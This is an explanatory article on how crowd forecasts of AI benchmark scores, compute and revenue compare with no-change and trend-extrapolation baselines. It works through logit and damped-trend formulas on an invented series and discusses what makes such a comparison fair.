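# Crowd forecasts of AI progress compared with simple trend extrapolation

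## What is being compared, and why use a trend line as the test?

To estimate how fast artificial intelligence will improve, forecasters can ask people and combine their answers, or extend past figures by a fixed rule. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, call these judgmental and statistical forecasting, and name trend extrapolation as the most common statistical technique. In its best-known success in AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig in 1995 plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Forecasting websites and research institutes now put many questions of this kind to crowds. Once the outcome is known, comparing the crowd's forecast with a trend line for the same question shows whether the crowd's judgment made the forecast more accurate.

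In a survey described in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked, for example, what the best AI score on the Cybench benchmark would be by 31 December 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a score, and Cybench consists of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The fastest human teams took between two minutes and 25 hours per task.

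The no-change answer is 35%, the best score the organisers knew of at the time. The crowd's answer was 62%, the median of the responses. The continued-growth answer is 66% for January 2026, which Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) projected by fitting curves to the release dates, user ratings and test scores of earlier models. They warned that the method might be too conservative.

The outcome was 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The crowd missed by 20 percentage points, the no-change answer by 47 and the trend by 16, so the crowd did far better than assuming no change and slightly worse than extending the trend. But one question cannot settle much, and this result is fragile. The organisers learned later that a US government institute had already measured a score of 45%, which would cut the no-change miss to 37 points. In Metaculus' *AI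 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which used the same questions, a much smaller crowd of eight forecasters had a combined forecast of 70.3%, closer than the trend.

### How a crowd produces a number

Metaculus is an online platform where anyone can register and forecast. On a question with a numerical answer, forecasters draw a probability distribution, a curve that shows how likely they think the possible outcomes are. They build it from up to five humps and choose how much weight each one carries. If the question has an open bound, they can also assign probability to results beyond that end of the scale.

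The site sums up each curve with its quartiles. The forecaster sees a one-in-four chance that the result will fall below the lower quartile, an even chance that it will fall below the median, and a one-in-four chance that it will exceed the upper quartile. One example is Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025* (2024). OSWorld tests AI systems on everyday computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet. In mid-June 2025 the 11 forecasters on that question had a combined median of 72.3%, with quartiles at 62.9% and 82.3%, so they gave even odds that the record would end up between those quartiles. It ended at 72.6%, 0.3 percentage points above the median, although by June the forecasters had already seen nearly half the year's progress.

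Metaculus combines individual forecasts by taking a median that gives recent predictions more weight. It prefers a median because one outlying forecaster affects it less than an average, which the site illustrates with an example that leaves out the weights. If two people put the chance of an event at 80% and 60%, the combined forecast is 70%. If a third person then says 20%, the median falls to 60%, while a simple average would fall to 53%. Metaculus also hides the combined forecast for a while after a question opens, so that the earliest predictions do not anchor everyone else. People can revise their forecasts until the question closes, so the combined forecast changes over time, and anyone who scores it has to choose which date's forecast to use.

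In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a forecasting platform that pays cash prizes. Participants forecast results on four AI benchmarks for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, and the payment rule rewarded honest probabilities. Forecasters again supplied distributions, but Steinhardt (2022) acknowledged in *AI forecasting one year in* that the interface sometimes limited how wide these could be. Eli Lifland, a participant, had complained about the limit in his notes on one question. He later estimated a roughly 40% chance that a looser limit would have put the eventual result inside his 90% interval. A crowd forecast can therefore look overconfident partly because the interface restricted what forecasters could enter.

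Expert panels choose their members. The largest one now running on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) of the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers every month. It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments, which were mostly about geopolitics. The institute reports a separate median for each group, so readers can check whether expertise helps, which they can't do with a single pooled number from an open website.

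The survey with the Cybench question was looser than any of these. Its organisers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, accepted one submission per person, and made every question optional. Of the 421 respondents, 345 answered the Cybench question. They could add an 80% interval, a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, but only 130 gave a valid one, so most of the Cybench forecasts can be scored only as point estimates.

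These procedures all rely on individual errors cancelling out. Metaculus says this works only if the whole group doesn't lean the same way. If most forecasters wrongly assume that progress will slow down, adding more of them makes the median more precise without correcting the error. A trend line doesn't assume a slowdown, so it is a useful check on errors that forecasters share.

### What the crowds forecast

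The most common target is a benchmark score, typically the highest that any system will have reached by a given date. Someone has to decide which claimed scores count. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) used the highest "credibly claimed" accuracy. Most scores are percentages, so growth has to slow as they near 100.

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model, has no such ceiling. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that it doubles about every nine months in large training runs, so it grows roughly 2.5-fold a year. Hardware performance has the longest record of steady growth. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip follows a smooth growth curve. They add that the semiconductor industry later used the curve in its planning, so the trend was to some extent a target as well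 as a forecast.

A newer measure is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR estimates. It is the length of software task that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. For LEAP's survey in April and May 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of that year were 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

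Revenue is the main commercial measure. Surveys usually ask for the combined annualized revenue of several companies, which is one month's revenue times twelve. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* announced a survey covering benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and "uplift", which is how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not.

All of these numbers become known within months or a few years, which is a large part of their appeal. Most public argument about AI forecasting concerns the date of human-level AI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) observes that the field has no resolved forecasts on that question to check its methods against. A crowd's forecasts of next year's benchmark scores can be checked, though their accuracy is an imperfect guide to the crowd's judgment about the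 2040s.

### Why a raw error is not enough

The survey crowd's forecast was 20 points too low on the Cybench question and $14.4 billion too low on the sum of three AI companies' revenues. Those two figures can't show which miss was worse, and converting both to percentages would not help much, because some quantities are easier to predict than others.

Economists have long tested forecasts by giving a mechanical rule the same task and comparing the errors. In *Yardsticks of Predictive Performance*, Zarnowitz (1967) described two simple rules that had "long been in use". The "same level" rule predicts that the next value will equal the present one, and the "same change" rule predicts that the last change will repeat itself. Zarnowitz got better results from a variant of the second rule that uses the average of past changes, and relied mainly on that variant and the same-level model. The no-change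 and trend baselines for AI are later versions of these two models.

Economists' forecasts of consumer spending had smaller errors than their forecasts of government spending, and much smaller errors than those of investment. But their consumer spending forecasts often came out worst when compared with the mechanical rules, because consumer spending had been rising so steadily that a straight line predicted it well. In one set of forecasts, the professionals did markedly worse than the line on all three main components of consumer spending.

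Zarnowitz's figures for US gross national product, the total output of the economy, show how much the choice of rule matters. The table gives three sets of professional forecasts for 1953 to 1963 next to the two models. The typical error is a root mean square, which gives large misses disproportionate weight.

| | Typical error ($ billion) | Relative to same level | Relative to average change | Correlation with actual yearly changes |
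|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast set G | 7.93 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Forecast set F | 8.84 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Forecast set E | 16.71 | 0.68 | 1.09 | 0.64 |
| Average-change model | 15.31 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Same-level model | 24.60 | 1.00 | 1.61 | – |

The errors in forecast set E were a third smaller than those of a no-change rule, but larger than those from extending the average trend. A no-change rule is easy to beat when a series grows most years, but Zarnowitz found that it did better than extending the trend at turning points and, in general, on irregular series.

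Most AI quantities grow, many of them fast, so a forecast of no change is easy to beat. It is even easier to beat for a best-so-far score, because a record cannot fall and no change is therefore the lowest reasonable forecast. A crowd that expects some improvement beats it whenever the expected improvement is less than twice the actual improvement. On Cybench, the score rose 47 points from the 35% in the survey, so any answer above 35%, including 100%, would have beaten the no-change forecast. The trend line is a harder test, and it is the one that matters for judging skill.

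By default, Metaculus uses an easier test than a trend line. According to its *Scores FAQ*, the "Baseline score" compares a numerical forecast with a flat distribution, which treats every value in the question's range as equally likely. A forecaster can earn a good score just by knowing roughly where the number stands today.

The other reason for the test is that crowd forecasts take more time and money than trend lines. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation over the first three. At that pace, 300 respondents spend about 220 hours per survey. Steinhardt paid a group of experienced forecasters around $2,500 for a forecast on a single mathematics benchmark. Fitting a line to public data takes an afternoon at most. The written explanations may be worth the expense however accurate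 the median forecasts are, since a trend line comes with no explanation, but the medians themselves ought to be better than a trend line that can be fitted for free.

Zarnowitz wrote that the simple rules set "minimal standards" that can weed out poor forecasts, but a forecast that beats them is not necessarily good. The ideal comparison would be with the best extrapolation anyone could make from a series' own past. Beating that would show that the forecaster's judgment, or knowledge of causes, added something. Nobody knows what that best extrapolation is for a benchmark with 18 months of history.

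A crowd that loses to a trend line may still have information that the line lacks. Set E had a larger typical error than the average-change model, but its predicted changes tracked the actual ones far better, with a correlation of 0.64 against 0.18. The model predicted nearly the same change every year and missed badly in the recession years of 1954 and 1958, while the forecasters had some idea of which years would be good or bad. They probably lost that advantage because their forecasts were too high or too low overall, a fault that Zarnowitz found in forecasts generally.

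Crowd forecasts and trend extrapolation also overlap, because forecasters extrapolate trends themselves. Steinhardt lists trend extrapolation among the standard techniques of the professionals on Hypermind. In the 2025 survey, Epoch AI found that many respondents who explained their revenue forecasts had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. On Cybench, by contrast, Epoch AI concluded from the explanations that people's forecasts were too low partly because they reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extrapolating. A crowd forecast usually combines a trend with people's reasons for departing from it. Scoring it against the trend alone therefore measures how much those departures helped or hurt accuracy, and a tie may only mean that most of the crowd extrapolated the same trend.

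Forecasters do not always draw the same trend line. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering problems, Epoch AI noticed that respondents who relied on past rates of improvement still made different forecasts, and it was not always clear which data they had used.

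## How are no-change and trend baselines built?

A baseline must be a written rule, so that anyone who applies it to the same data gets the same number. Whoever writes the rule decides which data series to use, where to end it, how to transform the numbers, how to estimate and project growth, and how much uncertainty to put around the result.

All of these steps use the series below, which gives the best score on an imaginary benchmark at the end of each half-year.

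| | Dec 2022 | Jun 2023 | Dec 2023 | Jun 2024 | Dec 2024 | Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score (invented) | 12% | 15% | 28% | 30% | 33% | 60% |

The task is to forecast the best score at the end of June 2026 without using anything dated after June 2025. In the formulas, T is the latest period with data and h is the number of periods ahead, so here h = 2.

### Choosing the series and the cut-off

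The series has to measure the same thing as the question. This is hard with AI benchmarks because a score depends on both the model and its scaffold, meaning the tools and instructions that surround it. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software-development problems, and got about 33%. The best public scaffold with the same model reached 62.2%. A series that switched from the simple scaffold to the best one would rise by about 29 points even if the model stayed the same. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made one forecast from their own uniform runs and another that also used the public leaderboards.

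They fitted their direct trends only to "frontier" models, those that no earlier model had outscored. This definition is sensible, but it leaves out periods when the record didn't change. If the record is ten months old at the cut-off, the data have no point for those ten months. The invented series avoids this problem by listing the record at fixed dates, even when it hasn't changed.

The baseline and the crowd should have the same information cut-off date. A difference of half a year can matter a great deal, because a cut-off at the end of December 2024 would exclude the jump from 33% to 60%.

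### The formulas, and why a score needs a logit

The no-change baseline is y(T+h) = y(T). It gives 60% for June 2026 and for every later date.

For a quantity with no upper limit, such as revenue, the usual trend baseline is a straight line on the logarithm. Equal steps in the logarithm are equal percentage changes, and the forecast can never turn negative. The formula is

log y(T+h) = log y(T) + μh,

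where μ is the average change in the logarithm per period. With m past changes, μ = [log y(T) − log y(T−m)] / m. The values in between cancel out, so only the two ends of the series affect the estimate. In the invented series the score rose fivefold over five periods, so μ = log(5)/5 = 0.322, or about 38% growth every half-year. Two more periods of that growth take 60 to 114. If the numbers were billions of dollars, 114 would be a reasonable forecast, but no system can score 114% on a test.

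A straight line on the raw percentages still exceeds 100%, only later. The average gain is 9.6 points per half-year, which gives 79% for June 2026 and 108% for December 2027.

The standard remedy is the logit, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the score as a fraction. The ratio p/(1−p) is the odds, the number of tasks solved for each task failed, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. A straight line on the logit therefore turns back into a curve that flattens towards 100% and never gets there. The formula is the same as before, with the logit in place of the logarithm:

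logit p(T+h) = logit p(T) + μh.

The odds in the invented series rose elevenfold over five periods, from 0.136 to 1.5, so μ = log(11)/5 = 0.480. If that trend continued, the odds would reach 3.9 after two more periods, a score of 80%, and 16.5 by December 2027, a score of 94%.

Both transformations need a correct upper limit, which is not always 100%. Some benchmarks contain questions with wrong answer keys, and others have no natural maximum. Hyndman's *Forecasting within limits* gives a version of the logit for any range from a to b: log((x−a)/(b−x)). For RE-Bench, where a score can exceed 1, Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling at 1.67, the average of what the benchmark's creators thought achievable on its tasks. If the true ceiling of the invented benchmark were 90%, the logit trend would give 76% instead of 80% for June 2026, and 87% instead of 94% for December 2027. The choice of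 ceiling matters most for scores that are already high and for distant dates.

It is safer to fix the ceiling in advance and state it than to estimate it from the data, because six points that have barely begun to flatten contain almost no information about it. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting S-curves even to energy technologies, which have far longer records than any AI benchmark.

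### Average changes or a fitted line

Many people would instead fit a regression line to all six points. On the logit scale, its slope is 0.433 per half-year, a little lower than the average change of 0.480. In June 2025 the line is at 53%, seven points below the record at that time. Extending it gives 73% for June 2026, compared with 80% from the average-change rule. Using the regression slope but starting from the record gives 78%, so most of the gap comes from the line's lower starting point.

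A regression treats a value above the line as a temporary deviation that should disappear. The average-change rule is a random walk with drift, in which each period adds the average growth plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, compared the two methods on the costs of 53 technologies and found the random walk more accurate on average, especially at short horizons. The random walk also suits benchmark records better, because a record stands until it is beaten.

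However, the average-change rule depends on only two data points, and the latest one both sets the starting point and affects the growth rate. With a cut-off of December 2024, the rule would have forecast 56% for June 2026. With a cut-off half a year later, it forecasts 80%. The regression forecast changes less, from 62% to 73%. Computing both is useful when a series has just jumped.

### Letting the trend fade

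A damped trend assumes that growth continues but shrinks by a fixed factor φ, between 0 and 1, in each period:

logit p(T+h) = logit p(T) + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) μ.

Setting φ = 1 gives the ordinary trend, and setting φ = 0 gives the no-change baseline. If φ = 0.8, the sum for two periods is 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, and the forecast for June 2026 is 75%. Over more periods the sum approaches φ/(1−φ), which is 4 here, so the forecast levels off at 91%. For a quantity with no upper limit, the logarithm replaces the logit.

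*Why the damped trend works* (Gardner and McKenzie, 2009) shows that φ can be read as the probability that growth survives each period, in a series whose growth runs at a constant rate until it stops abruptly. The damped forecast is then the average over all possible stopping times. With φ = 0.8, growth continues for four more periods on average, although the actual series might get none or ten. A forecaster cannot estimate φ from five changes and has to choose it beforehand.

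Here is what each rule gives for the invented series:

| Rule | June 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 60% |
| Straight line on raw percentages | 79% | 108% |
| Log-linear trend | 114% | 300% |
| Logit-linear trend, average change from latest record | 80% | 94% |
| Logit-linear trend, regression line | 73% | 91% |
| Damped logit trend, φ = 0.8 | 75% | 84% |

The usable trend rules give one-year-ahead forecasts that differ by at most seven points. That difference can still decide whether a crowd "beat the trend" on a single question, so researchers have to choose a rule before they know the outcome.

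### How well such rules have done elsewhere

Since 1982, researchers have tested forecasting methods on large collections of time series in the Makridakis competitions. According to Sirris, a Belgian industrial research centre, the simplest methods outperformed the advanced ones of the time in the first competition, and several later rounds confirmed this. Averaging several methods also reduced the error. No sophisticated method beat an average of a few simple smoothing methods until 2018, when one developed by Slawek Smyl of Uber did.

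Damped trends did particularly well. Gardner and McKenzie fitted a general damped-trend model to the 3,003 series of the third competition, known as M3, and estimated its parameters from the data. The fitted model included some kind of trend or drift in about 99% of the series and damped it in 84% or 70% of them, depending on how the starting values were chosen. It almost never reduced to plain no change. These figures describe which parameters fitted past data best, so they do not by themselves show that damping improved the forecasts. But Gardner cites a separate analysis of the M3 data in which applying a damped trend to every series compared favourably with complex procedures for choosing a method for each series. An earlier review, *Exponential smoothing*, had also found that policy difficult to beat.

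It is unclear how far this applies to AI. The M3 series are mostly ordinary business and economic data, and few of them grow as fast as AI revenue or training compute. Damping was also less common in the yearly series, which are the closest to AI data in length. Gardner and McKenzie's categories add up to 71% or 57% for those series. A damped trend is worth including alongside the undamped one, but the competitions are weak evidence that AI progress will slow.

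Technology costs are a closer comparison. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies by forecasting from past dates. Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows, was the most accurate, but a plain exponential trend was nearly as good. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018), in *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?*, examined 51 products and explained why the two so often give similar results. Their plot of the errors showed that when one law's forecast was far off, the other's was usually off in the same direction and by a similar amount.

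Richer data have not always helped either. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) forecast advances in 204 capabilities of electronic components, such as memory speed. They started with models that used only the history of the best products, then added indicators of competition between manufacturers and of the range of products on sale. The additions did not improve the forecasts, so a baseline that uses only a series' own past is less crude than it seems.

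### Putting a distribution around the trend

Crowds on sites such as Metaculus supply whole distributions, and a fair comparison needs the same from the baseline. Farmer and Lafond derived one from the random walk with drift. If each period's shock has standard deviation σ, and the forecaster estimates the growth rate from m past changes, the variance of the error h periods ahead is

σ²(h + h²/m).

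The h inside the bracket comes from future shocks, which nobody could forecast even if they knew the average growth rate exactly. Each new period adds one shock, with variance σ². The h²/m comes from not knowing the growth rate. An average of m changes has variance σ²/m, and an error in the rate repeats every period, so after h periods the error is h times as large and its variance is h² times as large. The two parts are equal when h = m, so when someone extrapolates five periods from five past changes, half the expected variance comes from error in the estimated growth rate.

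Hyndman and Athanasopoulos give the same formula in the *Prediction intervals* section of their forecasting textbook. A no-change forecast has no growth rate to estimate, so its variance is σ²h.

In the invented series, the five changes in the logit are 0.26, 0.79, 0.10, 0.14 and 1.11. Their average is 0.48 and their standard deviation is 0.45, which serves as the estimate of σ. For June 2026 the calculation runs as follows:

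- The bracket is 2 + 2²/5 = 2.8, so the variance is 0.45² × 2.8 = 0.57 and the standard deviation is 0.75.
- An 80% interval under a normal curve extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side. Because σ is itself an estimate from only five changes, Farmer and Lafond use Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails. With four degrees of freedom the multiplier is 1.53.
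- The central forecast is a logit of 1.36, so the interval is 1.36 ± 1.15, or 0.21 to 2.52.
- Converted back into scores, this is 55% to 93%, around a median of 80%.

The lower end is impossible because the record is already 60%. Farmer and Lafond worked with costs, which can rise or fall. For a record, the simplest fix is to move all the probability below 60% to 60% itself. The baseline then gives a 14% chance that nobody improves the record within the year, and its 80% interval becomes 60% to 93%.

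A no-change distribution centered on the current record of 60% puts half its probability on lower scores, but a record can't fall. Moving that half to exactly 60% fixes the problem. If the original distribution is normal and its standard deviation is measured around zero growth, there is a one-in-ten chance of a score above 82%.

Farmer and Lafond checked their formula by "hindcasting". They forecast from each possible past date, using the six most recent yearly values at that point, and compared the results with what happened. They made more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, for technologies from transistors and DNA sequencing to Japanese beer. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted at all horizons. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to positively correlated shocks, meaning that a year of unusually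 fast improvement tends to precede another. Doubling the variance in the invented example raises the upper end of the interval only from 93% to 95%, because the ceiling is close, but it raises the chance of no new record from 14% to 21%.

Even that may be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the full period. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop, so the exercise makes the trend look somewhat more accurate than it was. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, notes more generally that such intervals tend to be too narrow, because models often forecast new data less accurately than their fit to old data suggests.

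*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) brings together a decade of this group's models of technological performance. The group has since extended the approach to S-curves, the shape that a logit trend produces. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that solar will supply about 85 petawatt-hours of electricity a year worldwide in 2050, with a 90% interval from 18 to 290. The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, so even a well-tested method can leave great uncertainty about where a curve will flatten.

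### Series that jump, begin or stand still

AI records come in bursts between long standstills, whereas a random walk assumes shocks of broadly similar size in every period. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) found this pattern across 385 AI tasks and 10,439 algorithms, and in eight other fields, including superconductors and Formula 1 racing. The longer a task had gone without a record, the longer the likely wait for the next. If records arrived independently, the spread in record counts across tasks would grow no faster than the square root of the average count. In the data, it grew roughly in proportion to the average, so tasks that started out alike ended up with very different numbers of records. Yin and Wang measured waiting times in attempts, not months, so a rush of new models could shorten a standstill in calendar time.

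Using calendar years, M'Hamdi and Jeong found that 78% of the episodes of substantial improvement lasted a single year in the 29 types of electronic component they examined closely. In three-year windows that began with such an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain on average. Steady growth would put a third of the gain in the first year, although windows chosen because they begin with an advance will always look front-loaded. A trend that starts just after a jump can therefore predict too high a score. If the rise from 33% to 60% in the invented series were 79% of the gain over three periods, the score in June 2026 would be 67%, not 80%. This is only a rough indication of how large the error could be, because it applies yearly data on electronic components to half-yearly benchmark scores.

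Yin and Wang found that recent records make further records more likely. This is compatible with the other study, despite the apparent conflict, if the follow-up records are mostly small, as they are in Yin and Wang's own model, where runs of refinements follow rare radical changes. For a baseline, it is therefore better to estimate growth over several jumps where the data allow it. Farmer and Lafond found that errors kept falling as they lengthened the window from 4 to 16 changes, the longest they tested in the main comparison.

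New benchmarks rarely offer that many. In the invented series, the first two scores, 12% and 15%, would have given a forecast of 33% for June 2025. Adding the third score, 28%, would have raised that forecast to 65%. The uncertainty is equally hard to estimate. Because σ is itself an estimate, Farmer and Lafond multiply the expected squared error by (m−1)/(m−3), where m is the number of changes. That factor is 2 with five changes and 3 with four. With three changes the expected squared error is infinite, and with only one, σ cannot be estimated.

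Data from other series can help estimate σ. In Farmer and Lafond's data, a technology's yearly noise was roughly three-quarters of its yearly rate of improvement, so even a rough estimate of the growth rate gives a provisional σ. That relationship comes from the logarithms of costs, and there is no reason to expect it to hold exactly for logits of test scores.

A forecaster can also extrapolate a general measure of ability and then convert it into a score on the new benchmark. Pimpale and colleagues tested this on 38 models and six benchmarks, fitting to older models and forecasting newer ones. Extrapolating scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points. Forecasting user ratings first and converting them to scores reduced the error to 9.5 points, and using a common factor extracted from many benchmarks instead reduced it to 8.2. These errors come from few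 frontier models, so it is less certain which indirect method is better than that both beat the direct one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also places models on a single capability scale. It estimates that the frontier has risen by 0.55 units a year, and its simple extrapolation reaches about 4.4 units by October 2028. The extrapolation does not account for what drives the trend, and the rate may already have changed.

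Benchmarks near their ceiling create the opposite problem. On the logit scale, a rise from 97% to 98% is slightly larger than a rise from 50% to 60%, so one lucky answer can look like rapid progress. A perfect score has no finite logit. On a 40-task benchmark such as Cybench, a forecaster can count a perfect result as 39.5 tasks out of 40, but the estimated growth rate then depends heavily on that arbitrary half task. The point forecast changes little, because every reasonable rule puts it between the current record and 100%. For the same reason, a skilled crowd can barely outperform a no-change forecast on such a question, and the two will look equally good on a test set with many saturated benchmarks.

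## What makes the comparison fair, and how is it scored?

A comparison between a crowd and a baseline is fair if both use the same information, forecast the same quantity and give a probability distribution, and if the analyst chose the baseline before seeing the outcome. Real comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions. In the 2025 survey with the Cybench question, a major model came out while people were still answering, one benchmark's starting and final scores came from different testers, and another benchmark's tasks changed during the year.

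### The same information

A forecaster with more information will usually look more skilled. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns against confusing information with skill, and recommends reconstructing the data exactly as they stood on the day of the forecast, without later revisions.

The survey's revenue question shows why the publication date matters. The organisers told respondents that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had a combined annualized revenue of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. Epoch AI later put the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. A rule that triples revenue in a year gives $14.1 billion from the older figure and $19.2 billion from the newer one. The second is closer to the actual $30.4 billion only because it starts from a number the respondents did not have.

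Later data can also leak into a baseline indirectly. Climate scientists often compare forecasts with the average of past years, and sometimes that average includes the years they are testing the forecasts on. According to *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading*, leaving out only the year in question barely changes the results. An analyst of AI forecasts would make a similar mistake by fitting a ceiling or a damping factor to a series that runs past the cut-off. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) adds that smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it at the cut-off also leaks data, because later values then alter earlier ones.

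The survey's largest information problem was that OpenAI announced its o3 model about three weeks after the survey opened. AI Futures Project counted 138 forecasters who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after. The best reported score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 2% before the announcement and about 24% after it.

On that question, the early group's median was about 30 points too low and the late group's was about 10 points too high. The pooled median was 40%, close to the outcome of 40.7%, because the two groups missed in opposite directions. If more people had answered in the first three weeks, the pooled median would have been lower and the crowd would have looked worse.

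The pooled median also has no single no-change baseline. Assuming the record stays at 2% misses the outcome by 38.7 points, and assuming it stays at 24% misses by 16.7. It is fairer to score each group against the record it could have known. On that basis, the early group's miss was about 78% as large as its baseline's, and the late group's was about 60% as large. Both groups beat no change, but by much less than the pooled median, whose miss was under 2% as large as the older baseline's.

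Even this split is imperfect, because the organisers took several weeks to update the reference scores on the survey page. Epoch AI found that some respondents still seemed to rely on an old record of 55% on SWE-Bench Verified, the software benchmark, although o3 had reportedly reached 71.7%.

The same problem arises when a crowd can revise its forecasts. In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), 15 forecasters had a combined median of 65.7% early in 2025. The last estimate, from 22 forecasters, was 42.4%. The early median missed the result by 25 points, and the last one missed by less than two. Comparing the last estimate with a trend line drawn in January would mostly measure the value of eleven more months of news.

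### The same target

The 24% starting score on FrontierMath was an estimate. OpenAI had announced that o3 solved more than 25% of the problems, but the survey's rules excluded any system whose computing power cost more than a human expert's wages for the same work. Binksmith and colleagues therefore made a "best guess" at what o3 would have scored within that limit.

The final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, which runs its own tests. In April 2025, its first result for the released version of o3 was about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that both the model and the problem set could have changed since December. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was about 18.7%.

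A no-change forecast misses the outcome by 16.7 points if it starts from 24%, and by 22 points if it starts from 18.7%. A crowd that missed by 20 points would therefore lose to the first forecast and beat the second. Epoch AI's figure keeps the measurement consistent, but Epoch AI published it after the survey closed, so using it breaks the rule about equal information. An analyst should report the comparison for each starting score, because neither provides both consistent measurement and equal information.

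Traders also disagreed about the target. In the comments on Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, they argued over a score of 32% that OpenAI had reported for its smaller o3-mini model. One trader objected that this was more than double Epoch AI's own result for the model. Another replied that an earlier market had already paid out based on OpenAI's score.

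OSWorld, the benchmark of everyday computer tasks, had a different fault. Its creators revised it in July 2025 and kept the new version in the same place as the old one. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes fixes to about 300 problems. One task, for example, required a download option that a website had since removed. In another, a system could lose marks for how it handled an empty line between two paragraphs, although either way was reasonable.

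The lab wrote that it had mostly changed the grading code, to keep scores continuous, and had reworded tasks only where necessary. Epoch AI concluded in its review of the benchmark that the update had affected most of the task instructions, and that the lab had changed about another 10% since then. Roughly a tenth of the tasks also depend on live websites, so their difficulty can change even if nobody edits them.

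When the lab repairs a task that was impossible, scores can rise even if AI systems have not improved. The record on OSWorld rose from 24.5% at the end of 2024 to 72.6% at the end of 2025, and nobody knows how much of that came from repairs. If repairs added five points, the crowd's forecast of 60% would have missed by 7.6 points on the old tasks instead of 12.6. Repairs favor the highest forecast, so they make crowds look too cautious and steep trend lines look accurate. The crowd's miss also doubled when Epoch AI corrected the reported outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its results.

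The problem has already returned in the 2026 survey, which asks about Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. Forecasters had to answer by late January, but on 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the benchmark that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and seven removed problems in Tier 4, which must have had 50 before the changes. Scores on the new version are "higher across the board", according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Yet under the survey's rules, as copied in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, an updated version of comparable difficulty will decide the answer.

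The best remedy is to run the old record holder on both versions of the benchmark. If it scores six points higher on the new version, an analyst can raise the no-change baseline by six points and note that the crowd could not make the same adjustment.

### A baseline chosen before the outcome

The trend rules in the previous section gave forecasts of 73%, 75%, 78%, 79% and 80% for the same invented benchmark. Suppose the crowd had forecast 76% and the outcome was 73%. The regression line and the damped trend would have beaten the crowd, and the other three rules would have lost to it. An analyst who chooses the rule after seeing the outcome can therefore report that the crowd won or that it lost, using only correct numbers.

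A simple case shows how large this bias can be. Suppose a crowd and five baselines are all equally accurate, with independent errors. Each of the six is equally likely to be closest to the outcome, so the best of the five baselines beats the crowd five times out of six, while a baseline chosen in advance would beat it only half the time. Three starting dates, three transformations and the option of damping make 18 variants, and the best of them would beat the crowd 18 times out of 19. Real trend rules share much of their data, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. The bias can also favor the crowd, if the analyst reports the worst variant.

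In epidemiology, *Mind the Baseline* (2025) measured how much the choice of baseline matters by comparing ten of them on forecasts of COVID-19 and influenza. Between 10% and 93% of the influenza models beat the baseline, depending on which one was used, and some baselines also changed the ranking of the models. None of the ten met all the criteria for a good baseline, so looking for one correct rule won't settle the choice.

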